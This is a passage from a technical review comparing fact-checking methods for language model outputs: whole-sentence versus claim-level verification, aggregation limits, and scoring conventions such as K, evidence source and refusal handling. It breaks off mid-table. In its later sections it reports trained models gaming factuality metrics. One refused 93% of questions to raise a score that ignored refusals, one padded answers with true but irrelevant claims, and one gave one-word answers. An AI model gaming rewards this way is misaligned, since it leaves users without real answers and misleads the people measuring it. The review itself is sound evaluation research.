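Lenient labels, which penalize strict checkers, would also count against the older systems. The experts' low initial accuracy suggests that they overlooked many errors, since 120 of the 143 known-answer sentences contained a planted error. By the end they seem to have applied the rule more strictly. One sentence from the validation set says that several question-answering datasets used to test research agents all require several reasoning steps. One of them doesn't, and the human verdict was "contradictory", but DeepFact-Eval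 had passed the sentence.

The known-answer sentences partly avoid the circularity because their correct labels come from how Huang and colleagues constructed them, not from an audit. They also favor strict checkers, since a program that rejected every sentence would get 84% of them right, yet none of the other checkers beat DeepFact-Eval.

A worst-case calculation shows roughly how large the bias could be. After the last audit, the experts were still wrong on 9.1% of the known-answer sentences. Suppose that 9.1% of all the labels are wrong, that DeepFact-Eval agrees with every wrong label and that FIRE disagrees with every one. Correcting the labels would lower DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 83.4% to 74.3% and raise FIRE's from 58.5% to 67.6%, so DeepFact-Eval would still lead by about seven points. The 9.1% error rate is the weak point in this calculation, because the known-answer sentences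 mostly contain deliberate errors and nobody has independently measured how often the experts misjudged the other 478 sentences. When the experts labeled those again about a month later, they repeated 92.7% of their decisions, but they could see all the agents' verdicts this time.

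## Is it better to judge a sentence whole or in pieces?

A fact-checker can ask a verifier for one verdict on the whole Curie sentence or for a verdict on each of its four claims. DeepFact-Eval judges whole sentences and beat four checkers that judge separate claims, but it also searched more thoroughly, so this result doesn't show which method is better. Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of splitting. Splitting helped in some of them and hurt in others, usually for identifiable reasons.

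### The case for pieces

Claim verdicts show where the error is. An editor who learns that only the claim about the chemistry prize failed can correct one date, and a score can give credit for the other three claims. A single "unsupported" for the whole sentence allows neither. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) acknowledge this weakness in *MiniCheck*, which presents small verifiers that judge whole sentences and return only a score. Splitting the sentence is one way to find the faulty part. It is less clear how much this helps in practice, and *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* leaves open whether claim-level explanations help journalists find the disputed part of a statement or just give them more to read.

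Splitting also guards against a verifier that approves a long statement because the evidence matches part of it. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found this mistake repeatedly when the splitter had left a multi-part statement whole.

A broader comparison comes from research on uncertainty, which looks for errors without outside evidence. The method is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the other answers repeat each claim, since a model is more likely to repeat what it knows than what it invents. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested this on both claims and sentences, using five models and two sets of questions, one asking for biographies and the other for facts about science and geography. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen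 correct claim or sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. When each was checked for support in ten other answers, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.79 for claims and 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences. Claims did better in all ten combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.12.

This means correct and incorrect claims are easier to tell apart than correct and incorrect sentences. But the experiment never judged the same sentence both whole and by its claims, so it doesn't show that combining claim scores gives a better verdict on a sentence. The comparison also favored claims somewhat, since it left out subjective claims but kept every sentence. Claims and sentences also had very different error rates. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the automatic grader marked 72% of the claims correct but only 46% of the sentences.

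Claim scores are still useful for filtering errors out of an answer. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. A language model can then rewrite the answer from the claims that remain. Removing whole sentences would also discard the true claims in them.

One variant of the method worked better on sentences than on claims in seven of the ten combinations. It turns each unit into a question and checks whether the model answers consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different answers that are all correct. The original sentence listed all five professions, and a question about the full list has one correct answer.

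### The case for the whole

Judging a sentence whole avoids the errors that splitters make and preserves words such as "not", "or" and "because". It also needs only one verdict, though the verifier still has to check every fact. Tang and colleagues give the example of a summary sentence saying that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagrees about labor but accepts that airlines can't control the weather. A verifier judging the whole sentence has to notice that the source supports only half of the claimed disagreement.

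Tang and colleagues trained their verifiers to judge a claim whole while checking every fact in it. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when read together. It then wrote one document containing all the sentences and further documents that each left one sentence out. Each incomplete document supports every fact but one, which trains the verifier to reject a claim if any fact is unsupported. The best version, MiniCheck-FT5, has only 770 million parameters, but it came within a point of GPT-4 on a benchmark of ten human-labeled datasets.

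Tang and colleagues then tested whether splitting would help. They split each sentence into atomic claims, typically two to four, and passed it only if the verifier accepted all of them. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the ten datasets:

| Verifier | Whole sentence | Split, all claims must pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7% | 73.2% |
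| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| SummaC, basic version | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% |
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Splitting sentences raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the benchmark from $107 to $212 and changed its accuracy by 0.3 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that checkers shouldn't split sentences unless doing so clearly improves accuracy.

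Two features of the test limit that conclusion. First, two of the ten datasets come from TofuEval, whose somewhat lenient labels lower the scores of strict checkers. Second, the checkers received the source documents and didn't have to search for evidence. Tang and colleagues note that a checker may still need atomic claims to find the right evidence, even if it doesn't need them to reach a verdict.

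### Strong verifiers, long texts and noisy searches

Earlier results had also conflicted. Kamoi and colleagues found that splitting their Wikipedia sentences into claims helped an older verifier, while Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit on the same data. In another study, splitting answers into claims made ChatGPT's verdicts more accurate but GPT-4's less accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain these differences in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by varying the text, the splitter and the verifier.

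Their texts included 382 Wikipedia sentences, 184 short ChatGPT answers and 396 much longer Bing Chat answers. They ran a separate search for each claim and combined the claim scores by the harmonic mean. The MiniCheck model they used was a later version with 7 billion parameters. The table gives some of their balanced accuracies:

| Text and verifier | Not split | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore's prompt |
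|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| Bing Chat answers, MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Bing Chat answers, GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

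The second row is the most informative, because it shows a good verifier losing between three and nine points when it judged Wikipedia sentences in pieces. Lenient labels can't explain the loss, because these sentences come from WiCE, whose labels follow a strict rule. Most of the gains elsewhere in the table are two points or less on a few hundred texts, so they could be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues also report F1, which rises from 0.48 to about 0.68 for MiniCheck when the ChatGPT answers are split, with all three splitters. This gain is misleading because splitting mainly made the verifier approve more answers, both good and bad. A program that approved all 184 answers would have an F1 of 0.70, since 99 of them were supported.

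Hu and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity k. If k is the complexity of the whole text and k′ the average complexity of its pieces, then

accuracy without splitting = A(k) · (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(k′) · (1 − E)

Here e is the chance that a bad search makes the verdict wrong, and E is the combined chance of an error from the splitter or any of the searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 20%. If a weak verifier would judge 60% of whole texts and 80% of pieces correctly without these errors, splitting raises its accuracy from 57% to 64%. For a strong verifier that would judge 85% and 90% correctly, splitting lowers accuracy from 81% to 72%, because the pieces are only slightly easier to judge and the added errors outweigh that gain.

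The formula is useful for thinking about the problem, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure e or E. Verifier strength can't be the whole explanation, because the two weakest verifiers in Tang and colleagues' test lost the most from splitting. Lu and colleagues found that each verifier suits a particular size of claim, which may partly explain this result.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the length of the text. Hu and colleagues joined up to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split the result into a set number of claims. For a single sentence, F1 was highest without splitting (0.94) and fell to 0.85 with nine claims. For five sentences, it was 0.75 without splitting, 0.86 with three or four claims and 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. This supports splitting a long answer into pieces about the size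 of a sentence or larger, but not splitting the sentences themselves.

Much of the loss in accuracy came from poor splitting, which is partly avoidable. Hu and colleagues had a language model check each list of claims for mistakes and rewrite it. The model could also choose to leave the text whole. With FActScore's prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting. Some of that gain may come from texts the model chose not to split.

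Whether splitting helps also depends on the evidence. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims involving numbers, found that breaking claims into questions improved the verdicts, especially on claims with conflicting evidence. It attributes the improvement to better searches for claims that are only partly correct. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* also found gains from matched evidence. Together with Tang and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that splitting a sentence is more useful for finding evidence than for reaching a verdict. A checker could search for each detail separately and then judge the whole sentence against all the evidence it found.

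### When an incomplete answer counts as wrong

Comparing the two approaches can also be unfair if one gets more detailed instructions. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) used similarly detailed prompts for both kinds of judge. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported in a single call. One judge listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference. Another judged the candidate as a whole. A third listed the claims in the *reference* and checked whether the candidate covered them.

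The questions came from three datasets, with 200 questions and 400 candidate answers from each. On TruthfulQA, the wrong answers were common misconceptions. On ASQA, whose questions have several correct answers depending on how the reader interprets them, the weaker candidates contained only about half of the reference's answers. The table gives the share of labels each design got right:

| Judge | ASQA: candidate in pieces | ASQA: whole | ASQA: reference in pieces | TruthfulQA: candidate in pieces | TruthfulQA: whole |
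|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 96.3% | 93.0% |

Judging the whole answer was clearly better than judging it in pieces on ASQA, and it used fewer tokens. It was also two to seven points better on QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are long lists. On TruthfulQA, judging in pieces was slightly better, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges.

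The ASQA result has little to do with factual accuracy. Suppose the reference states that Curie won prizes in physics and chemistry, and the candidate mentions only physics. Everything in the candidate is true, so a judge that checks its claims one by one will call it supported. That verdict is correct for factual precision, but Zhang's labels count it as a mistake because the answer is incomplete. Splitting the reference works so well on ASQA because it produces a list of the facts the candidate might have left out.

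Zhang also labeled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were officially labeled incomplete. One of these gave the correct date for the 13th Amendment's ratification but omitted the date it passed. By Zhang's labels, judging in pieces was right on 54 or 55 of the 60 answers, depending on the judge, and judging whole was right on 52 or 53. The reversal is a difference of only one or two answers and rests on one person's labels, but it shows how easily the definition of "correct" can change which method scores higher.

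The whole-answer prompt mentioned completeness, but the main claim-by-claim prompt didn't. A revised claim-by-claim prompt that did mention it still did worse on a sample of 50 ASQA answers. With Opus 4.6, it was right on 78% of them, compared with 88% to 94% for different versions of the whole-answer prompt.

All of Zhang's judges received the entire candidate, even when they listed its claims. In FActScore or VeriScore, the verifier receives one claim at a time, which can remove context. Zhang's experiment doesn't test the effect of that loss.

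### Splitting only the difficult sentences

*ElementCheck* chooses whether to judge each sentence whole or in pieces. A language model first lists the pairs of things the sentence connects, such as Curie and Warsaw. The pairs form a network, and the system measures its diameter, the number of links between the two things furthest apart. If the network is connected and its diameter is at most three, the verifier judges the sentence whole. Otherwise, it judges each pair separately but still receives the full sentence.

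Suppose the model links each prize in the Curie sentence to Curie and each year to its prize. The path from 1903 to 1910 then has four links (1903, physics prize, Curie, chemistry prize, 1910), so the verifier would check the pairs. "She shared the physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" has a smaller network, so the verifier would judge it whole.

The system combines the pair verdicts using the ordered rule. If the result is inconclusive, it rewrites the unsettled pairs as small claims that include the necessary context, searches again, and applies the rule to the new verdicts.

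The researchers tested this on a set of 5,020 sentences, which they made by matching the human-checked claims from Wan and colleagues' benchmark to the sentences they came from. To compare systems fairly, they looked at 2,468 sentences on which ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact had all given verdicts, with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| System | Balanced accuracy, two labels | Balanced accuracy, three labels |
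|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FaStFact | 65.1% | 48.0% |

When the contradictory and inconclusive verdicts were merged, ElementCheck did no better than VeriScore, which splits every sentence. It did better only when the checker had to distinguish false sentences from inconclusive ones. But it made fewer model calls, about 26 per response, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

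The most useful step seems to be searching again for unsettled details. In a test without the routing step, the system caught 16% of unsupported sentences when it had to stop after its first judgment. When it could rewrite the unsettled parts and search again, it caught 52%, but the share of supported sentences it passed fell from 95% to 89%. Retrieving twice as many results in the first search didn't help. A search for a small claim evidently finds things that a search for the whole sentence misses, which agrees with the results from *QuanTemp*.

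Choosing the right sentences to split mattered much less. In a simplified test, splitting the 37% of sentences selected by the network rule gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%. Splitting the same number of sentences chosen at random, by length or by the number of things mentioned gave between 65.1% and 65.7%. On this evidence, the network rule is hardly better than picking sentences at random, though the network may still be a reasonable measure of complexity.

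### When every claim is true and the whole is false

All the experiments so far assume that a perfect verifier would reach the same verdict whether it judged a sentence whole or in pieces. That assumption fails for a sentence such as "Because Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." Both claims are true separately, but the sentence is false because her birthplace was not the reason she won. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give a similar example, in which Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

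No aggregation rule can fix this. Replacing "because" with "and" in the Curie example makes the sentence true but leaves its two claims unchanged. A verifier that judges each claim separately therefore gives the same verdicts, v₁ and v₂, for both sentences. Any rule f, including the minimum, the mean and the ordered rule, then returns the same result, f(v₁, v₂), for the true sentence and the false one.

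The same thing can happen across a whole response. Chiang and Lee studied biographies that mix up people with the same name. Llama 2, for instance, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia lists a swimmer of that name who was born in 1936 and an American football figure of that name who died in 1970. Each claim is true of one of the two men, but together they describe a person who never existed.

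FActScore gives 100% to this biography, which mixes facts about two men with the same name, if either man's page counts as evidence. Chiang and Lee's version accepts evidence from the page of anyone with that name. The original FActScore checks a biography against a single page, so it would detect the mixture if the person's identity is known in advance. A checker that searches the web separately for each claim lacks this protection.

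Their remedy, D-FActScore, groups the claims before checking them. Two claims belong to the same group if a reader who knows nothing else would think they describe the same person. The checker then picks the one Wikipedia page that best fits each group and uses only that page. If there are G groups and Sᵢ claims in group i are supported by its page, then

D-FActScore = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_G) / |C|

where |C| is again the number of all claims. Suppose a biography claims that Hanley was a swimmer, was born in 1936 and died in 1970. All three claims form one group. If the checker picks the swimmer's page, the year of death fails and the score is 2/3.

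Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and had language models write biographies from the five Wikipedia passages that a search returned for each name. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

The Llama model scored three points higher than Tulu under FActScore but five points lower under D-FActScore. It was better at copying sentences from the passages but worse at distinguishing people with the same name. On average, its biographies contained facts about 1.7 people but read as if they described one. The names were chosen to provoke this error and the models are old, so the score gaps don't show how often models combine facts about different people in ordinary use.

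An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but gave scores four to eight points higher. D-FActScore still judges claims one at a time. It works because the grouping step restores information about which claims concern the same person, which splitting had removed.

### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested another kind of lost information, the order of events. In their opening example, Mike is violent toward Amy, the two break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A false version reports the same events but puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

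MontageLie is a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new, false summary one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, only 5% to 15% were. People who checked 200 of the false summaries agreed that nearly all of them changed the meaning without changing the events.

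The table shows how well different methods told true summaries from false ones, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing:

| Method | Unit judged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claim | 0.50 |
| SummaC, basic version | Sentence | 0.52 |
| SummaC, trained version | Sentence | 0.56 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole summary | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.64 |

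FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from the argument about aggregation rules. The sentence-level methods did little better than ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap, which scored about 0.54. Judging sentences whole therefore doesn't solve the problem when the false information comes from the order of the sentences.

The same GPT-4o-mini model scored 0.64 when it read the entire summary, which is much better but still poor. It scored 0.69 on the easiest versions and 0.59 on the hardest. Several smaller models that read the whole summary scored about 0.50. Reading the whole summary lets a judge notice a false order only if the judge is good enough. Current models are much stronger than these and would probably do better. A stronger verifier wouldn't help FActScore, because FActScore never passes the order of the events to the verifier.

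### Turning the connection into a claim

Someone who prefers to judge a sentence in pieces can reply that the splitter missed a claim. "Because Curie was born in Warsaw, she won the physics prize" contains three claims: that she was born in Warsaw, that she won the prize, and that the first caused the second. If the splitter extracts the third, the verifier can reject it, and the sentence then scores 2/3, or fails under an all-or-nothing rule.

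Zheng and colleagues apply this idea to the order of events. Their checker, DoveScore, separates descriptions from events, verifies each, and checks whether the events are in the right order. They report that it beats existing claim-level and sentence-level methods by more than eight points, which puts it roughly level with GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary.

The reply is correct in principle, but the extra claims add work. Ten events can form 45 pairs, and a biography with 35 claims has 595. Order is easier, because checking the nine pairs of neighboring events establishes the order of all ten. Causes, contrasts and comparisons have no such shortcut, so the splitter has to identify which of the possible connections the text makes.

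Claims about connections are also harder to verify. Many pages give Curie's birthplace or the date of the prize, but few would discuss whether one caused the other. The verdict will often be inconclusive, as it was for the claim linking stuffed tigers to the Meiji era.

The new claims can also distort the score. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a sentence states that France cancelled 183 visas and deported 118 people because of a politician's criticism. Their splitter first dropped the cause, and the corrected version includes it in both the claim about the visas and the claim about the deportations. If both events happened, but for some other reason, the original split scores 1 and the corrected one scores 0. A separate claim for the cause would give two true claims and one false one, for a score of 2/3.

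Implied connections are the hardest to extract. The false story about Amy doesn't have to state that her outing caused the violence, because readers will infer it from the order. A splitter that extracts only what the text states will miss the accusation. If it also extracts what readers are likely to infer, it will catch the accusation, but writers will sometimes be penalized for claims they never made.

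## Can scores from different fact-checkers be compared?

Two factuality scores are comparable only if the same conventions produced them, and a shared metric name doesn't guarantee that. Three papers apply VeriScore to the same small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) and *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) each describe training it to make fewer factual errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such training works. The table gives the model's scores before factuality training, on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of about 250 user requests that call for facts.

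| Paper | Measure | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Factual precision | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Factual precision | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| Amatya and colleagues | F1@K | 37.0% | 61.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | F1@K | 48.2% | 71.6% |

All of these figures could be correct. Chen and colleagues asked for 183 biographies, while Amatya and colleagues scored 490. Luo and colleagues first taught the model to reason before answering, so they didn't start from quite the same model. They also define K as the expected number of correct claims, while Amatya and colleagues used the median number of all extracted claims. On Alpaca-Fact, the two precision figures nearly agree, but Chen and colleagues counted 30.7 supported claims per response and Amatya and colleagues only 19.9, perhaps partly because the latter limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

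The next table lists the conventions that must match. If a paper publishes its claim verdicts, other researchers can undo some of these choices with arithmetic. For the rest, they have to rerun part of the fact-checker.

| Convention | Common choices | Can others change it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Claim, sentence or response | Yes, if each claim is linked to its sentence |
| Label merging | Inconclusive claims fail, pass or drop out | Yes, with the unmerged labels |
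| Unverifiable text | Extracted and counted, or skipped | Only if the list includes and marks it |
| Responses with no claims | Score 0, score 1 or drop out | Yes, if the paper lists them |
| Averaging | All claims pooled, or one score per response | Yes |
| K | A fixed number, or a median from some set of models | Yes |
| Relevance | All supported claims count, or only relevant ones | Only with relevance labels |
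| Evidence source | One Wikipedia page, web snippets or full pages | No, the verifier must run again |
| Splitting method | Any of the prompts compared earlier | No, the whole fact-checker must run again |

### Scoring the same text twice

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods and scored every version with VeriScore. FLAME and FactAlign learn from preference data collected in advance. KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO (the study's name for Chen and colleagues' method) use reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its own outputs. None of the five clearly beat Llama-3.1-8B without this training. The only significant gains in the long-answer tests were a small one for FactGRPO and a misleading one for FAITH, which had learned to answer in a word or two. The training budgets were smaller than in the original papers, so these results don't refute them.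 FactGRPO, for example, got about a tenth of its published training steps.

When the study's team ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. SAFE's scores also varied: two runs on one model's answers to 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points of F1@100, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. The team first scored FactAlign's published model and its base model in separate runs and found a gain of 2.7 points, which is within that noise. They then scored both models together on 190 prompts and again found a gain of 2.7 points, but with an interval from 1.3 to 4.2. A small difference between scores from separate runs is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, even if both runs used the same software.

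Scores are comparable only if the prompts and the judge also match. A language model wrote the questions in LongFact, and replacing the 2024 questions with a version generated in 2026 shifted an unchanged model's scores by about 19 points. On TruthfulQA, where a language model judges short answers, switching judges changed up to a third of the labels.

### Pooled claims and average responses

FActScore averages precision over responses, so a response with three claims counts as much as one with 50. The alternative is to pool all the claims and divide once, which gives long responses more weight. Amatya and colleagues report the average along with the mean numbers of supported and extracted claims, and dividing one mean by the other gives the pooled figure. For biographies, the results are:

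| Version of the model | Average per response | All claims pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 43% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 43% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 40% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 45% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 38% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | about 65% |

Pooling the claims raises every score. Responses with many claims must have been more accurate than those with few, and responses with no claims lower the average but don't affect the pooled score. Excluding FAITH, FLAME ranks fourth of five by the average and first when the claims are pooled. The top four averages are too close to rank with any confidence, but two papers that each reported a different column could still name different winners.

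### Responses with no claims

FAITH's average precision on Alpaca-Fact depends heavily on how responses with no claims are scored, because its one-word answers rarely contained a claim that VeriScore could extract. The average was 0.101 when responses with no claims scored 0, and 0.781 when they were left out. The ratio of the two figures implies that only about 13% of responses contained a claim. Under a rule that passes a response unless something in it fails, the responses with no claims would score 1 and the average would be about 0.97.

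Leaving refusals out of a score can also reward a model for refusing. KnowRL's designers ignore refusals, and under their rule its published model's score on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after. But the model went from refusing 10% of the questions to refusing 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

### The choice of K

VeriScore's designers set K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, to the median number of claims extracted from a group of models' responses, so adding or removing a model can change everyone else's score. Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses with the values of K that different groups in their study would have given. The table shows F1@K on biographies:

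| Group that sets K | K | Untrained | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six runs from an earlier scoring pass | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One model alone | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score falls 11 points from the first row to the last, although its text and verdicts are the same in every row. The models' ranking doesn't change here, but it can when their responses differ more in length. Suppose one response has four claims, all supported, and another has 20 claims, 14 of them supported. With K at 4, the short response scores 1.00 and the long one 0.82, but with K at 20 the short one scores 0.33 and the long one 0.70.

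K also affected whether a result was significant. With K at 20, FactGRPO's only significant gain was in F1@K on biographies after irrelevant claims had been removed. Adding its second training run to the group would have raised K to 23 and made that gain non-significant. Amatya and colleagues reasonably kept K at 20 so that one run couldn't change every other score, but a gain that depends on choosing 20 over 23 is weak evidence that the method works.

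Chen and colleagues reject K altogether. They call it a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many claims a good answer should contain. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the usual formula caps it at 1.

They report precision and the number of supported claims separately. This is better for comparison because a reader can calculate a pooled F1@K for any K from the two numbers, but can't recover them from F1@K alone. However, Wanner and colleagues' comparison of prompts showed that the count still depends on the splitter.

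### Evidence and relevance

To test the effect of the evidence source, Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims with the same verifier, using passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the other versions that wrote full biographies lost about 20 points. The passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Many of the rest may be true but missing from Wikipedia, or in a part of the article that the search didn't return.

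The ranking also changed, with FLAME and FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to above it. FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Whether that training improved precision on biographies therefore depends on which source the checker uses. A FActScore based on Wikipedia and a VeriScore based on Google could differ by 20 points solely because their sources differ.

Checker accuracy depends on the evidence as well, as the tests in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* showed.

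VeriScore counts a supported claim even if it has nothing to do with the question. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one version of FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. Almost everything it wrote was true, so the response scores 0.93 out of 1 on the accuracy part of FactGRPO's training reward. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, precision among the versions that wrote full answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. FactGRPO had the highest precision on Alpaca-Fact before the filter (62.4%) and tied for the lowest of these versions after it (47.1%), although the differences between them are not significant.

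In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model with rewards for precision and the number of supported claims, but not for relevance. Its average precision on six sets of prompts rose from 45.0% to 74.5%, and its supported claims rose from 23.5 to 38.3 per response. These gains came partly from general facts that didn't help answer the question, and a language model judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced the reward for the number of supported claims with one for relevance, precision was lower (68.1%), but the judge preferred the trained model's responses 54.4% of the time.

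### An audit of 300 verdicts

In Amatya and colleagues' study, two authors independently labeled 300 extracted claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labeled. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

VeriScore's precision is therefore probably too low. It accepted 43% of the untrained model's biography claims. If the evidence supported 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones, as in the audit, the share of supported claims would be 0.43 · 0.97 + 0.57 · 0.35, or about 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit covered several versions of the model and two kinds of prompt, and its rates leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed. A fact-checker with a different balance of mistakes would give the same biographies a different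 score, even if it followed every convention in the table.

The relevance filter had a similar bias. Its decisions were correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits. Song and colleagues had objected to SAFE's relevance check for the same reason.

Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims. In one biography of a singer, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. Even an extractor designed to skip unverifiable text still adds some of it to the score's denominator.

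### Reference labels have conventions too

Checker accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because each dataset converts annotators' judgments into reference labels differently. Wang and colleagues' Factcheck-Bench contains 678 claims. Annotators judged 472 true and 159 false, and couldn't settle 30 even after searching by hand. The other 17 were opinions or not claims at all. *OpenFactCheck* merges the last two groups into 47 "unknown" claims, although only the 30 unsettled ones are factual claims.

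When Xie and colleagues tested FIRE on this collection, they kept 631 claims. They describe the original labels as supported, partially supported, not supported and refuted. They counted supported and partially supported claims as true and refuted claims as false, and dropped the "not supported" claims. But in Wang and colleagues' own description, the four labels are complete support, partial support, refutation and irrelevance, and they apply to individual pieces of evidence, while claims are labeled true, false or lacking enough evidence. The 631 claims match the total of 472 true and 159 false claims, so the clearest effect of the conversion was to remove the 30 factual claims that lacked enough evidence.

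Wang and colleagues illustrate partial support with the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. A passage that mentions only that Musk is CEO partly supports the claim. Another passage may confirm the rest, so partial support from one source doesn't make a claim partly true. If the rest stays unsettled, the claim counts as true under the conversion that Xie and colleagues describe. In DeepFact, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, a sentence making the same claim would be inconclusive and therefore unsupported.

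Huang and colleagues report that DeepFact-Eval scored 82% on Factcheck-Bench and 83.4% on their own benchmark. These scores can't be compared directly, because Factcheck-Bench contains no unsettled claims, while their benchmark counts every unsettled sentence as a failure.

Factcheck-Bench also labels whole responses, using a strict rule. Wang and colleagues report that 61 of the 94 responses contain factual errors, 31 are correct and two have nothing to check. By their counts, 53 responses contain a false claim and 19 contain an unsettled one. These counts add up to 61 if 11 responses contain both kinds and eight contain unsettled claims but no false ones. In that case, 65% of the responses fail if unsettled claims count as errors and 56% fail if they don't.

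FELM, an earlier collection of answers by language models, has a true-or-false label for each segment, which is roughly a sentence. *OpenFactCheck* counts 532 segments in the part about world knowledge, 147 of them false (28%). Xie and colleagues counted the same material as 184 whole responses, 85 of them false (46%). A higher percentage is expected if one false segment makes the whole response false.

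Their results table seems to mix the two units. It gives a program that always answers "true" an F1 of 0.84 on true items, which is correct for the 532 segments. On the 184 whole responses that FIRE judged, that program would get 0.70. The table below compares the published baselines with baselines recalculated for whole responses:

| Measure | FIRE with GPT-4o | Constant answer, as published | Constant answer, recalculated |
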